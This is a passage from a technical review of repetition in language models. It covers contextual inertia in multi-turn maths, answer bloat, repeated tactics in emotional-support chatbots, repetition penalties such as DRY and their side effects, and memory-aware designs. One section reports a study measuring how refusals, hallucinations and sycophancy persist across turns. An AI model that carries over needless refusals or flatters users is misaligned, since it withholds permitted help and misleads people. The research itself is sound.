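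Chen and colleagues call this contextual inertia. To measure it, they split maths problems into pieces and tested conversations in which the user either adds a condition in each message or starts with a complete problem containing wrong numbers and then corrects them. OpenAI's GPT-4o rated how closely the reasoning in the tested model's final response matched the reasoning in the response before it, from 1 (a fresh approach) to 5 (near-identical). Most pairs scored 4 or 5. The distribution of ratings was almost the same whether the final answer was right or wrong, and ratings by Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro showed the same pattern.

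A later response should resemble an earlier one when the earlier reasoning was correct and the user has only supplied the last missing number. But models kept bad reasoning as readily as good reasoning. To measure the effect, Chen and colleagues collected wrong final answers to problems that the model usually solved when it saw all the information at once. GPT-4o attributed 70% to 90% or more of these errors to earlier responses. For GPT-5-mini and o3, two later OpenAI models that reason at length before answering, the share was still over 70%. These figures depend on a model's judgement about causes. When two successive responses contain related mistakes, the judge will probably attribute the second mistake to the first, even if the model being tested would have made it anyway.

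A separate test checked whether the models could still solve the problems when the user added information gradually. The chance of a correct answer in one attempt fell by more than 20% on average, while the chance that at least one of eight attempts was correct fell by less than 7%. Chen and colleagues conclude that the models still have the ability but the conversation history steers them away from using it. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because counting success in any of eight attempts can hide large drops in accuracy. If a model's accuracy on every problem fell from 80% to 60%, its chance of succeeding at least once in eight attempts would fall by less than a tenth of a percentage point. The result does show that the models can usually still produce the right answer within eight attempts.

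To reduce contextual inertia, Chen and colleagues used the model's own behaviour on complete questions as a guide. They merged the user's messages into one full question, $i^{\text{full}}$, and kept only the conversations in which the model did worse than it did on the merged question. During training, they rewarded correct final responses and added a bonus called a single-turn anchor:

$$R_s = \Bigl(\prod_{t=1}^{n} \pi_{\text{ref}}(m_t \mid i^{\text{full}}, m_{<t})\Bigr)^{1/n}$$

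Here $m_t$ is the $t$-th of the response's $n$ tokens, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the probability the original model gives that token after seeing only the merged question. The bonus is therefore high when the response resembles what the original model would have written if the user had asked everything at once. The bonus has one eighth the weight of correctness.

Average accuracy in multi-turn conversations rose by 10 to 14 percentage points across four models with three to seven billion parameters, while accuracy on complete questions barely changed. GPT-4o's similarity ratings stayed high after good histories and fell after bad ones. The trained model ignored the insurance in the therapy problem and answered $3,000.

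### Longer answers

Later answers can also grow longer because they carry over material from earlier ones. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) split the instructions for existing test tasks into pieces, which a simulated user revealed one message at a time. One conversation opens with "How long before Jay's ready for the snowball fight?" and later supplies the number of snowballs Jay needs, how fast he makes them and how fast they melt. Across 15 models, six tasks and more than 200,000 simulated conversations, performance was 39% lower on average than when the models received the full instructions at once.

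The models often answered before they had enough information and then built on that answer. On programming and maths tasks, conversations scored an average of 31 out of 100 when the first full answer came in the first fifth of the exchange, and 64 when it came in the last fifth. The researchers did not control the timing, so some of the gap may reflect differences between problems, but the pattern held for almost all the models.

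Laban and colleagues call the resulting growth answer bloat. On three of the four tasks where they measured it, the first answer in a conversation was about as long as an answer to the full instructions. Each later answer was longer, and the final ones were 20% to 300% longer than single-message answers. Correct answers grew too, so wrong answers do not account for all of the growth. Correct programs averaged 850 characters after a conversation, 27% more than the 668 after a single message, and correct database queries were 14% longer. These figures may understate the effect, because the problems that models still solve over a conversation are probably the easier ones, which tend to have shorter solutions.

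Answer bloat is a form of redundancy in which each new answer keeps material that the user's later messages have made unnecessary. Laban and colleagues suggest this happens because the models fail to discard assumptions from their earlier attempts. A user who asks for a small correction may get back the old answer with more added to it.

One of their other tests gives better evidence that the history itself lowers performance. After revealing the pieces one by one, the simulated user restated all of them in a final message. GPT-4o scored 77 across four tasks this way, but 91 when it received the same list at the start of a fresh conversation. For the smaller GPT-4o mini, the scores were 67 and 84. The restated list held all the information each model needed, and the model had already had several chances to answer, but it still did worse than with no history. The history also contained the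 user's scattered messages, so the model's own answers may not account for the whole gap. All 15 models date from early 2025 or before, and newer models may behave differently.

### Do refusals and mistakes persist?

A related idea is that a conversation can settle into a type of behaviour. After one refusal, for instance, a model may be more likely to refuse the next request. In *Old Habits Die Hard*, Simhi, Barez and colleagues (2026) studied refusals, hallucinations (false or invented answers) and sycophancy (telling users what they seem to want to hear). For each of six question sets, they tested three open models (Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and GPT-OSS-20B) on 100 conversations of 20 turns, each made up of questions on similar topics.

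They treated a conversation as a sequence of two states. In state $+$ the behaviour is present in a response, and in state $-$ it is absent. They then added the chances of staying in each state:

$$P(+ \mid +) + P(- \mid -)$$

This sum is called the trace. If the previous response makes no difference, the chance of a refusal is the same after a refusal as after an answer, and the trace is 1. A trace above 1 means that behaviour tends to persist. The average was 1.31. Refusals had the highest values, at 1.57 and 1.59 on two sets of questions. The values were 1.33 and 1.14 for sycophancy, and 1.13 and 1.12 for hallucination. The most recent response had the largest effect, and responses two or three turns back had a small one.

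A trace above 1 can arise even if the history has no effect, because similar questions get similar treatment. Suppose a model ignores its history. In half of its conversations it gets questions that it refuses 90% of the time, and in the other half, questions that it refuses 30% of the time. After a refusal, it will refuse again 75% of the time, and after an answer, it will answer again 62.5% of the time, so the trace is 1.375. Simhi and colleagues deliberately put similar questions next to each other. When they shuffled the questions, the average trace fell to 1.06. They take this to mean that a change of topic weakens the effect of the history, but one would also expect the drop if much of the original effect came from the questions.

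To deal with this, they compared cases in which Llama got the same question after different earlier behaviour. The two probabilities of staying in the same state then added up to between 1.03 and 1.20, averaging about 1.10. (The published labels for the two probabilities seem to be swapped, but that does not affect the sum.) For refusals, the sums were 1.17 and 1.05, far below the 1.57 and 1.59 in the main experiment. The figures are not strictly comparable, because the main experiment averaged three models and used more questions. Still, they suggest that earlier responses have a real but fairly small effect.

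In Simhi and colleagues' conversations on similar topics, Llama gave both kinds of response to between 9% and 33% of the questions that came up more than once. They used greedy decoding, so random sampling cannot explain the difference. Something in the context must have changed the response, though not necessarily toward the previous one.

The History-Echoes framework also includes a second measurement, of the models' internal states. Simhi and colleagues recorded a list of numbers from inside the network at the start of each response. They averaged these lists separately for responses that showed a behaviour and responses that did not, then measured the angle between the two averages. The angle was 34 to 67 degrees for refusals and 6 to 14 degrees for hallucinations. Across models and question sets, larger angles went with higher traces, with a rank correlation of 0.78. Simhi and colleagues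 describe this as a geometric trap that keeps the model in its current state. However, when they put the questions in random order, the angles stayed about the same while most of the persistence disappeared, which counts against that reading. A wide angle may mean only that the network represents refusing and answering very differently. Simhi and colleagues acknowledge that their work does not strictly demonstrate causation.

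### Repeated moves in emotional support

Conversational moves can persist in the same way. Zhan and colleagues applied their classifier of ten supportive tactics to 322 real conversations between people and chatbots, with 1,719 replies from GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2, and to 50 conversations between two people. A tactic that appeared in one chatbot reply appeared again in the next 50% to 56% of the time, compared with 27% for human supporters. The chatbots gave advice in 64% to 89% of their replies and asked questions in 25% to 34%, while human supporters asked questions in 42%. The tactics chatbots used most were also the ones they repeated most.

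Scores based on wording detect part of this repetition. About 10% of the two-word phrases in a chatbot's reply also appeared in its previous reply, compared with 2% for people. But these scores miss a move repeated in different words, and they make the repetition look minor, since 90% of the phrases were new. Embedding-based scores such as BERTScore miss the difference between chatbots and people because two replies to the same person are usually about the same problem, so they come out as similar whoever wrote them.

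Some of the gap comes from length, since longer replies have room for more tactics. Human replies in the test conversations averaged 21 words and two tactics. Replies from Qwen3 models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters averaged 70 to 75 words and about 4.5 tactics. If supporters chose tactics at random, a tactic would recur 20% of the time with two tactics per reply and 45% of the time with 4.5. Random choice would therefore produce most of the difference in repetition between people and the Qwen3 models.

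Chatbots were also much more likely to use a tactic if their previous reply had used it, while for people the previous reply made little difference. This suggests that the chatbots' repetition was not just chance. Users could cause some of it, because a person who keeps asking for advice will keep getting it.

This repetition may matter to users. In 69 of the conversations, users rated the chatbot afterwards, and those whose chatbot repeated more tactics were less willing to use it again (a correlation of −0.29). This was the only significant result among eight tests, and it would not remain significant after correcting for the number of tests.

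Zhan and colleagues then trained the two Qwen3 models with a method called MINT. Its reward combines a score for the quality of a reply with a score for how much its mix of tactics differs from that of the previous reply:

$$D_{\text{KL}}(Q_t \,\|\, P_{t-1}) = \sum_{k=1}^{10} Q_t(k) \log \frac{Q_t(k)}{P_{t-1}(k)}$$

$Q_t(k)$ is the share of tactic $k$ in the current reply, and $P_{t-1}(k)$ is its share in the previous one. The method adds 0.1 to each tactic's count to avoid dividing by zero. If the previous reply had two sentences of validation and two of advice, a new reply with the same mix scores 0, while a reply of four questions scores about 2.9. The score cannot exceed 5.

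The results for the larger model are below. The last column shows the repetition expected if the model chose tactics at random, which is the number of tactics per reply divided by ten.

| Supporter or method | Empathy rating (1–5) | Tactics per reply | Chance that a tactic recurs | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human supporters | 2.90 | 2.0 | 0.27 | 0.20 |
| Plain prompt | 3.75 | 4.7 | 0.57 | 0.47 |
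| Prompt listing tactics already used | 3.78 | 4.5 | 0.40 | 0.45 |
| Training for quality only | 4.62 | 6.6 | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| Quality plus varied tokens | 4.58 | 5.6 | 0.57 | 0.56 |
| Quality plus change from previous reply (MINT) | 4.67 | 4.7 | 0.42 | 0.47 |
| Quality plus many tactics per reply | 3.49 | 8.8 | 0.86 | 0.88 |

MINT cut repetition from 0.57 to 0.42, slightly below the chance level, so the model was actively changing its tactics. The smaller model stayed at 0.51, the same as with the plain prompt. MINT also raised the empathy rating by an average of 25% across the two models, but training for quality alone produced nearly all of that gain. Another language model gave the ratings, and the trained replies were more than twice as long as the untrained ones, which may have raised their scores.

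MINT may also have replaced one habit with another. Unrequested advice fell by 40% to 45%, but the rating for encouraging the user to say more rose from about 1.6 to 4.8 out of 5, which means that nearly every reply invited the user to continue. The prompt that listed earlier tactics needed no training and reduced repetition to 0.40 in both models, but empathy improved much less.

### Do the training results confirm the causes?

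In the "try again" experiment, the reward included a penalty for repeated answers. The rise in different answers shows that the penalty worked, but not that low entropy had caused the repeats. The models also had their earlier attempts in the context throughout training, so they may have learned to avoid those answers while their underlying preferences stayed just as strong.

A better test would be to raise a model's entropy directly and see whether it repeats itself less. Zhan and colleagues' comparison with varied tokens comes close, because it rewarded the model for spreading probability more evenly over its next tokens. In the larger model, the recurrence of tactics fell from 0.67 to 0.57, but the number of tactics per reply also fell, and the expected recurrence fell by the same amount. This is little evidence that low entropy over tokens causes repeated tactics. It is weaker evidence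 about short maths answers, where a few tokens decide the result.

Chen and colleagues' training is more informative, because its reward did not depend on similarity to earlier responses. Even so, most of the gain did not depend on the anchor. Ordinary reinforcement learning in multi-turn conversations, which rewarded only correct final answers, achieved 60% to 88% of the improvement in the four models. The drop in similarity after bad histories is also partly automatic, since a correct answer that follows faulty reasoning has to differ from it. The strongest result comes from a version that used only the anchor, without checking whether answers were correct, and did about as well as the full method. This version could learn only to respond as if the user had asked the whole question at once, so its success supports the view that the history was harmful.

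MINT provides little evidence on whether a model's own replies cause the repetition. Zhan and colleagues tested it only on conversations between people, so each new reply followed human replies, not the model's own. They explain that if they replaced a human reply, the next user message would no longer make sense. Their result shows that a model can learn to vary its tactics when someone else's replies are in the context, but not whether it would keep doing so over a conversation in which every earlier reply was its own. Training for diversity can also go wrong in long runs, as when Kong and colleagues' closed-loop runs degenerated into different kinds of nonsense.

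All three training studies used models with eight billion parameters or fewer, and none compared the same model with and without its own responses in the context. Laban and colleagues' experiment with restated instructions comes closest, but it measures the effect of the whole history, a loss of 14 to 18 points. Favourite answers are easier to demonstrate because they appear in repeated fresh calls. A record of past responses could help a model that keeps returning to a favourite answer by showing which answers it has already given, but a model that imitates its history may imitate the record too. The prompt in Zhan and colleagues' experiment avoided this risk by naming the tactics already used and telling the model to prefer others.

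## What do repetition penalties do, and what can they not reach?

Repetition penalties adjust the model's logits before the softmax turns them into probabilities. They do not change the model, so a developer can add one without any training. Penalties differ in what they count as a repeat, how much they subtract and how far back they look.

### The multiplicative penalty, with a worked example

Keskar and colleagues introduced the best-known rule in 2019 with CTRL, a language model from the software company Salesforce. *RAID* (2024), a benchmark for detectors of machine-written text, gives an early form of the rule, which divides the logit of every token already generated by a number $\theta$ greater than 1. This goes wrong for negative logits. Dividing −2 by 1.3 gives −1.54, which makes the token more likely. Hollows (2026), in *Gauge dependence and structured-output corruption in sign-branched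 repetition penalties*, traces the usual repair to a 2019 fix in Hugging Face's library, one of the main programs for running open models. The repaired rule divides positive logits and multiplies negative ones:

$$z' = \begin{cases} z/\theta & \text{if } z \ge 0 \\ z \cdot \theta & \text{if } z < 0 \end{cases}$$

Suppose a model has already used "great" and "the", and its three candidates for the next token are "great", "the" and "excellent". A penalty of 1.3 changes their scores as follows.

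| Token | Used before | Logit | Probability | Logit after penalty | Probability after penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| great | yes | 3.0 | 0.40 | 2.31 | 0.31 |
| the | yes | 2.8 | 0.33 | 2.15 | 0.27 |
| excellent | no | 2.6 | 0.27 | 2.60 | 0.42 |

After the repetition penalty, the model picks "excellent", which it had ranked last among the candidates. If the earlier text called something "great", the reader gets the same praise in another word. The penalty also makes "the" less likely, although the word carries no idea of its own and no writer can avoid reusing it.

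The strength of the penalty also depends on the overall level of the logits, which is arbitrary. Adding the same number to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so the model might just as well have produced logits of 13.0, 12.8 and 12.6. A penalty of 1.3 would then subtract 3 from the logit of "great" instead of 0.7, and the probability of "excellent" would be 0.88 instead of 0.42. Logits of that size are normal. Hollows measured five models and found a median top logit between 13 and 25 in four of them, and −161 in the small GPT-2.

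To see how much this matters, Hollows ran the same models twice, once with 5 added to every logit and once with 5 subtracted. Without a penalty, the two runs were identical. With a penalty of 1.3, between 58% and 96% of the tokens differed, though much of that difference arises because texts stay different once they diverge. A setting that works well on one model may therefore be far too weak or too strong on another.

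### Presence and frequency penalties, n-gram bans and DRY

Presence and frequency penalties avoid that problem by subtracting. If token $v$ has appeared $c(v)$ times, the two rules together give

$$z'_v = z_v - \alpha_p \cdot [c(v) > 0] - \alpha_f \cdot c(v)$$

where the bracket equals 1 if the token has appeared at all and 0 otherwise. The presence penalty $\alpha_p$ applies once, however often the token recurs, and the frequency penalty $\alpha_f$ grows with every use. In the example, a presence penalty of 0.5 gives "great" 0.34, "the" 0.28 and "excellent" 0.38, so the synonym still wins, by less. For a frequency penalty of 0.1, suppose "great" has appeared once and "the" ten times. The probabilities become 0.48, 0.16 and 0.36. The repeated adjective has gained, because the rule took most from the function word.

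A ban on repeated n-grams prevents phrases from recurring. With $n = 3$, it sets a token's logit to minus infinity if that token and the two before it would form a three-token sequence already in the text. If "it was great" has already appeared, for example, the model can't generate "great" after "it was" again. The ban also blocks phrases that have to recur.

DRY, short for "Don't Repeat Yourself", is a graded version of the same idea. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann proposed it in 2024, and several programs for running open models on one's own hardware now include it. For each candidate token $v$, the program finds the longest run of tokens at the end of the current text that also occurs earlier, where it led to $v$. If that run has $m$ tokens, the rule is

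$$z'_v = z_v - \lambda \beta^{\,m-L} \quad \text{if } m \ge L$$

and the logit stays as it was otherwise. The usual settings are $\lambda = 0.8$, $\beta = 1.75$ and $L = 2$. A match of two tokens costs 0.8, one of four tokens costs 2.45, and one of seven tokens costs 13.1, which divides the odds of the token by about half a million.

In the example, if the text ends in "it was" and contains an earlier "it was great", DRY lowers the probability of "great" to 0.23 and raises "the" to 0.42 and "excellent" to 0.35. It changes nothing if no earlier phrase matches the end of the text. DRY has sequence breakers, by default the newline, colon, quotation mark and asterisk. A match cannot run across a breaker, and DRY never penalises the breakers. These exceptions help protect bullet points and speakers' names in a script.

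Repetition penalties differ in which text they count. Hugging Face's multiplicative penalty counts every token in the input, which in a chat includes the user's messages and any earlier responses the application has resent. The formula in *RAID* counts only what the model has generated. By default, llama.cpp counts the last 64 tokens. DRY looks back over a range the operator sets.

### Why some penalties cannot end a loop

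Self-reinforcement makes a loop more probable with each copy, so a fixed penalty may stop working. Chen and Wang (2026), in *When Do Repetition Loops Lock?*, worked out when this happens. Under nucleus sampling with a threshold of 0.9, the next token of the loop becomes the only candidate once its probability reaches 0.9. If every token in the repeated passage reaches that probability, the loop can never end, and Chen and Wang call it locked.

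A penalty of fixed size $D$ only raises the probability at which a token locks. Subtracting 1 from the token's logit raises this threshold from 0.9 to 0.961, and subtracting 3 raises it to 0.9945. Tokens in many loops exceed even 0.9945. After 200 copies of a sentence, the typical token had a probability of about 0.9975 in the least affected of 11 models, and a higher one in the others.

Chen and Wang repeated 150 texts up to 200 times in each model and counted how many were still locked over the last ten copies. The last column gives the range across the models, which had between 1.5 and 9 billion parameters.

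| Penalty added to nucleus sampling at 0.9 | Grows with each copy? | Texts still locked |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 71–100% |
| Presence penalty of 1.0 | No | 19–100% |
| Frequency penalty of 0.5, last 64 tokens | Only until the window is full | 15–99% |
| Mild multiplicative penalty, last 64 tokens | No | 7–99% |
| Strong multiplicative penalty, last 64 tokens | No | 0–35% |
| Frequency penalty, whole text | Yes, steadily | 0% |
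| DRY, last 4,096 tokens | Yes, faster each time, unless breakers interrupt | 0–2% |

The 64-token window limits how many times the penalty can count a token. If a model keeps repeating a 30-token sentence, a token that occurs once in the sentence appears at most three times in the window, so with a frequency penalty of 0.5, the total penalty on that token never exceeds 1.5.

A loop that isn't locked can still run until the response ends, because the chance of escape at each repetition can be tiny. When Chen and Wang sampled from the full distribution at a temperature of 0.6, no loop could lock, but Qwen3-4B still looped to the 3,000-token limit in 53 of 360 attempts at structured output, compared with 59 under its default settings.

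### How well penalties stop verbatim repetition

Weidmann, Roush and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Repeat Yourself*, ran the largest comparison. They tested three models, with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, on nine kinds of prompt, including stressful dialogues, long chats, tables and texts to copy exactly. Their main measure was the suffix-extension rate, the share of steps at which the chosen token continues a run of at least four tokens that has appeared before. Across 16,566 responses, DRY reduced this rate by 47%, from 0.124 to 0.065. The rate was 0.083 with the multiplicative penalty, 0.097 with the frequency penalty and 0.112 with the presence penalty. A ban on repeated four-token runs lowered it further than DRY did, to 0.043.

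A placebo penalty altered logits as often as DRY did but chose the tokens without regard to earlier phrases. Its rate was 0.121, almost the same as with no penalty, so DRY's gain came from matching phrases and not from disturbing the model. In matched pairs of responses, DRY clearly reduced the rate in 38% of pairs and raised it in 4%.

The effect held in larger models, where the rate fell from 0.088 to 0.042 in Llama-3-70B-Instruct and from 0.076 to 0.039 in GPT-OSS-120B. Both models ran with their weights compressed to lower precision.

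Human readers noticed the difference too. Three annotators judged each of 600 pairs of responses from a 7-billion-parameter model, comparing DRY with either no penalty or a multiplicative penalty. Against no penalty, DRY was better at avoiding loops in 48% of comparisons, tied in 45% and worse in 7%, with no clear difference in fluency. Against a multiplicative penalty of 1.15, its formatting was better in 64% of comparisons and worse in 8%.

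One of the researchers invented DRY, so independent tests matter more. The responses in the main comparison were also at most 256 tokens, too short to show what happens late in a long answer, though the long-chat prompts did include earlier turns.

Penalties can also work in production, within limits. *Solving LLM Repetition Problem in Production* (Wang, Zou and Min, 2025) describes a system that reads banking software and writes explanations and diagrams of it. A batch of 20 transactions took 28 minutes when the model didn't get stuck, but in about three quarters of the runs it did, and those took 40 to 160 minutes. In the stuck runs, the model kept adding near-identical business rules, listed the same method name over and over, or closed its diagram code with an endless series of "endif" lines.

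A presence penalty of 1.2 reduced the first kind of loop from 9 of 30 cases to none. Weaker penalties left some loops, and stronger ones lowered human ratings of quality, by 5% at 2.0. The same penalty did not work for the other two kinds. Wang and colleagues give no figures for those failures, but Chen and Wang's analysis suggests a reason. Repeating one short name dozens of times makes the model very likely to produce it again, and a presence penalty subtracts the same amount from the name's score however many times it has appeared.

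Beam search develops several candidate texts in parallel and keeps those with the highest total probability. With five candidates and a setting that stops the search as soon as five complete texts exist, none of 20 runs repeated itself, compared with 17 of 22 under greedy decoding. Without that setting, six of ten beam search runs repeated themselves.

Wang and colleagues credit the search for alternatives, but the gap between the two versions suggests a simpler explanation. A looping candidate never finishes, so stopping early may return only the candidates that finished. Greedy decoding is also the method most prone to loops, and the study did not compare beam search with ordinary sampling.

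The team also trained the model with direct preference optimisation, which uses pairs of good and looping answers. Repetition fell from 60% to 2% for method names and from 45% to zero for diagrams, on tests of 25 and 28 cases.

The machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka advises developers to check for simpler faults before adding any penalty, because a missing end-of-turn marker or the wrong chat format can make a model run on indefinitely.

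### Words instead of ideas

Every rule so far compares tokens. The two sympathetic replies above share only the word "this", so a penalty that counted the first reply would make "this" slightly less likely in the second but would not penalize any other word in it. DRY would do nothing, because the replies have no phrase in common.

Weidmann and colleagues acknowledge that DRY does not address semantic repetition. Neither they nor Chen and Wang measured whether ideas recurred in different words. The worked example shows that a penalty can push a model toward a synonym, but not how often this happens. Some systems compare the meaning of a draft with that of past responses, which requires a record of those responses.

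Code can also repeat in structure. Dong, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Rethinking Repetition Problems of LLMs in Code Generation* that programs more often repeat a pattern than an exact string. A model may write one "if" statement after another with a new condition each time, as in the banking system's list of rules. Their alternative uses the programming language's grammar to detect the pattern, then lowers the probability of the tokens that continue it.

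An ordinary repetition penalty still helped in tests by Dong and colleagues. On ordinary programming problems, every program CodeLlama-7B generated with greedy decoding reached the limit of 1,024 tokens. With a repetition penalty, the average length was 689 tokens, and one measure of the share of repeated material fell from 0.60 to 0.37.

### Damage to names, code and formats

Some tokens have to recur. JSON, a common format for passing data between programs, needs a quotation mark around every name and a comma between entries. A multiplicative penalty lowers the scores of those marks as soon as they have appeared once. If the correct mark has a logit of $z$ and leads an unused rival by $g$, greedy decoding switches to the rival when

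$$g < z\left(1 - \frac{1}{\theta}\right)$$

If the correct mark has a logit of 20, a penalty of 1.3 lowers it by about 4.6, so the mark still ranks above an unpenalized rival only if it was at least about 100 times as likely before the penalty.

Hollows asked Qwen2.5-Coder-7B to produce JSON for 200 real-world specifications. Without a penalty, 97% of the outputs were valid. With a penalty of 1.3, 23% were valid, and most of those came from specifications that required almost nothing. With llama.cpp's 64-token window, 12% were valid, compared with 29% when the penalty covered more text, because the shorter window concentrated the penalty on the most recent marks.

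A penalty of 1.1 did little harm, leaving 95.5% of outputs valid. Chen and Wang even found that a penalty of 1.1 over 4,096 tokens roughly doubled the share of valid JSON from Qwen3-4B, from 27% to 51%, probably because loops had been ruining much of its output. But 22 of 360 responses still looped until they reached the length limit.

Hollows proposes converting the logits to log-probabilities before applying the penalty. This removes the dependence on an arbitrary zero point and restored the rate of valid JSON to 97% at a penalty of 1.3. However, on six of seven models, no setting of the repaired rule suppressed repetition as much as the ordinary rule does at 1.3.

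Repetition penalties can also damage names and quotations. Raschka notes that a strong penalty can keep "York" from following "New", and warns about function names in code. In Weidmann and colleagues' human study, annotators noted that the multiplicative penalty broke bulleted lists and caused errors in speakers' names.

DRY's breakers reduce this damage. In one test, DRY penalised a format-required token at 1.2% of steps with breakers and 28.4% without them. But breakers also stop a match at every quotation mark or newline, so a loop made of short pieces separated by these marks never produces a long match, and DRY's penalty stays small.

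Chen and Wang inserted colons into repeated 24-token texts at different spacings. Of the texts that had locked under nucleus sampling, 61% stayed locked with DRY when there was a colon after every six tokens, but only 0.2% did when there was one after every eight. The same pattern appeared when six models generated text freely, mostly tables, lists and data records. Loops with no breaker, or with a stretch of at least eight tokens without one, fell from 233 under the default settings to none with DRY. Loops with only shorter stretches fell from 215 to 199.

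Their remedy adds a second rule that ignores breakers. It counts how many times the same 24 tokens have led to the same next token, and from the second occasion it subtracts a penalty that triples with each further copy:

$$0.8 \times 3^{\,c-2} \quad \text{for } c \ge 2$$

Here $c$ is the count. In 1,800 attempts at structured output by five models, 319 looped to the length limit under default settings, 150 with DRY, and none with DRY plus the count rule.

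Neither rule can distinguish a loop from repetition the user asked for. Chen and Wang gave Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-4B tasks such as copying a sentence eight times or writing a song with the same chorus after each verse. The models succeeded 95% and 91% of the time by default, but 10% and 12% with DRY.

Weidmann and colleagues report that DRY halved the suffix-extension rate on prompts that call for refrains and repeated labels, and they count this as moderate, graduated suppression. Their measure doesn't distinguish a chorus from a loop, so the lower rate may mean that the model failed to do what the prompt asked.

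### Lost accuracy

The evidence conflicts on whether the DRY penalty harms reasoning. Weidmann and colleagues found that Llama-3-70B-Instruct solved 92.1% of a set of school maths problems without a penalty and 92.0% with DRY, compared with 88.4% under a multiplicative penalty and 81.2% under a ban on repeated phrases. Chen and Wang found that DRY lowered accuracy by 2.5 to 14.2 percentage points on the same problems and a harder set of 500.

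The two experiments differ in several ways that could matter. Chen and Wang's models were much smaller, and their DRY setting looked back 4,096 tokens instead of 1,024. Long derivations restate the same expressions, and DRY starts to penalise a repeated phrase at its third token, so a longer look-back leads it to discourage more correct steps. When they replaced DRY's phrase-length rule with the count rule alone, accuracy returned to normal, and only one of the 1,800 structured outputs looped to the limit. This supports the view that a penalty can stop loops without hurting reasoning if it applies only after a long passage recurs. However, four of the five models produced fewer of the requested items than with DRY.

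The older rules can also be tuned to reduce repetition without losing much quality. In *RAP*, Huang, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) propose Repetition-Aware Performance, a score that combines how well a model does a task with how much it repeats itself. They tested 12 open models with 2 to 70 billion parameters on question answering and translation. Excessive penalties lowered quality, but the score helped to find settings that reduced repetition considerably with little loss of quality. Each model is likely to need its own search, because the multiplicative rule has an arbitrary zero point.

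Training is another place to penalise repetition, and there the cost can be larger. Huang, Zhang and Cardie (2025), in *HAPO*, trained models to give shorter solutions to maths problems. Their method stores the length of the shortest correct solution so far for each problem and rewards the model for beating it. In one experiment they added a penalty for repeated three-token phrases:

$$r = [\text{correct}] + r_{\text{length}} - r_{\text{rep}}$$

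The first term is 1 for a correct answer, the second rewards brevity, and the third is the share of the response's tokens that are in repeated phrases. A correct solution with 40% of its tokens in such phrases would lose 0.4.

With the repetition penalty, average accuracy on three maths tests fell from 62.2% to 54.8% in a model with 1.5 billion parameters, and the average solution shrank from 3,937 to 3,394 tokens. The researchers suspect that the penalty was too strong and suggest a smaller weight and longer phrases. But the repetition term itself may not be the cause. In another experiment, they used no repetition penalty and compared each solution with the average length of earlier correct ones instead of the shortest, and accuracy was 55.9% at 3,523 tokens. Both changes shortened the solutions, and a small model may need the extra steps.

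### Windows, interfaces and fresh calls

A repetition penalty acts only on repeats of text inside its window. A 64-token window holds about 48 words of English, so by the end of a 75-word reply it no longer covers the reply's opening or any of the previous reply. DRY's range of 1,024 tokens covers roughly 770 words, or a few turns of an ordinary chat. A loop can also be longer than the window. If a 100-token passage repeats, a word that occurs once in it has always left a 64-token window before it appears again.

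Counting the whole text, however, penalizes common words too heavily. "The" makes up about one word in twenty of ordinary English, so after 2,000 words a frequency penalty of 0.3 has subtracted about 30 from its logit, effectively banning the word. In *Lempel-Ziv Penalty*, Ginart, Kodali and colleagues (2025) observed that under such a penalty QwQ-32B, a model that reasons at length before answering, repeated one token until the penalty grew too large, then switched to another token and repeated that.

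Their alternative borrows from file compression. A compressor stores a repeated passage as a pointer to the earlier copy, so a token that merely continues the copy adds almost nothing to the file, while an unexpected token adds a lot. The rule adds each token's cost to its logit:

$$z'_v = z_v + \alpha \, \Delta_v$$

Here $\Delta_v$ is the number of bits that token $v$ would add, and $\alpha$ sets the strength. Lengthening a four-token match to five adds about a third of a bit. A token with no earlier match adds 18 bits if the vocabulary has 131,072 entries. Ginart and colleagues report that, with this penalty, reasoning models could use greedy decoding without loops or loss of ability, whereas the frequency and multiplicative penalties left loops in up to 4% or more of responses. They expect the rule to do worse when a user asks for repetition.

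Not every developer can use these rules, because a penalty has to change logits. Someone who receives only finished text from a company's server can use only the settings the company offers. Hollows lists presence and frequency penalties as the usual controls on such services. DRY is available in llama.cpp and some other programs that people run themselves. *RAID* reports that the AI company Cohere had published no explanation of its presence penalty by May 2024, even after the researchers asked.

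Settings can also fail without warning. Wang and colleagues found that one program in their system was not passing its settings on to the next, and Hollows found that a llama.cpp option described as covering the whole context switched the penalty off. Ollama, a popular program for running models at home, applies a multiplicative penalty of 1.1 by default, so its users may be using one without knowing it.

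A repetition penalty cannot reduce repetition across separate calls, because each call starts with no earlier responses to count. A marketing team that requests a hundred slogans could paste the earlier ones into each new request. If the penalty counts words in the prompt, it would then lower the scores of the words in those slogans, including the brand name, which every slogan needs.

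## How can a system keep and use a record of what it has said?

A marketing team that wants a hundred different slogans from separate model calls needs a record of the slogans it already has and a rule for using that record. Memory-aware designs provide both, but they differ in where they store the record and which step of producing a response it affects.

Most systems that keep and use a record of what they have said follow a version of the same loop. After each response, the system writes the response, or something derived from it, to a record. When the next request arrives, the system retrieves some or all of the record, and the model generates a draft. The system then compares the draft with the record and either accepts it or tries again. An ordinary chat application stores the messages and resends them, but shows the user whatever the model produces without making this comparison.

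A survey of multi-turn systems by Li, Shen and colleagues (2025), *Beyond Single-Turn*, writes the generation step as

$$r_t \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid h_t, z_t)$$

where $r_t$ is the response at turn $t$, $h_t$ is the conversation so far, $z_t$ is any extra material such as a summary or retrieved passages, and $\pi_\theta$ is the model's distribution over responses. A design can change $h_t$ or $z_t$, change how the model picks tokens, or act on $r_t$ once it exists.

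| Where the record sits | What the system does with it | Step that changes |
|---|---|---|
| Full transcript in the context | Resends every earlier message | Retrieve |
| Summary or structured state | Rewrites a short description after each turn | Write |
| Searchable store of past responses | Fetches the entries closest to the new request | Retrieve |
| Exclusion list | Pastes earlier outputs into the prompt with an instruction to avoid them | Generate, through the prompt |
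| Filter | Rejects a finished draft that is too close to a past response | Compare, then accept or retry |
| Similarity penalty | Lowers the scores of tokens that would make the draft resemble past responses | Generate, through token choice |
| Memory inside the network | Keeps a compressed trace in the network's own state or weights | Write and retrieve, inside the model |

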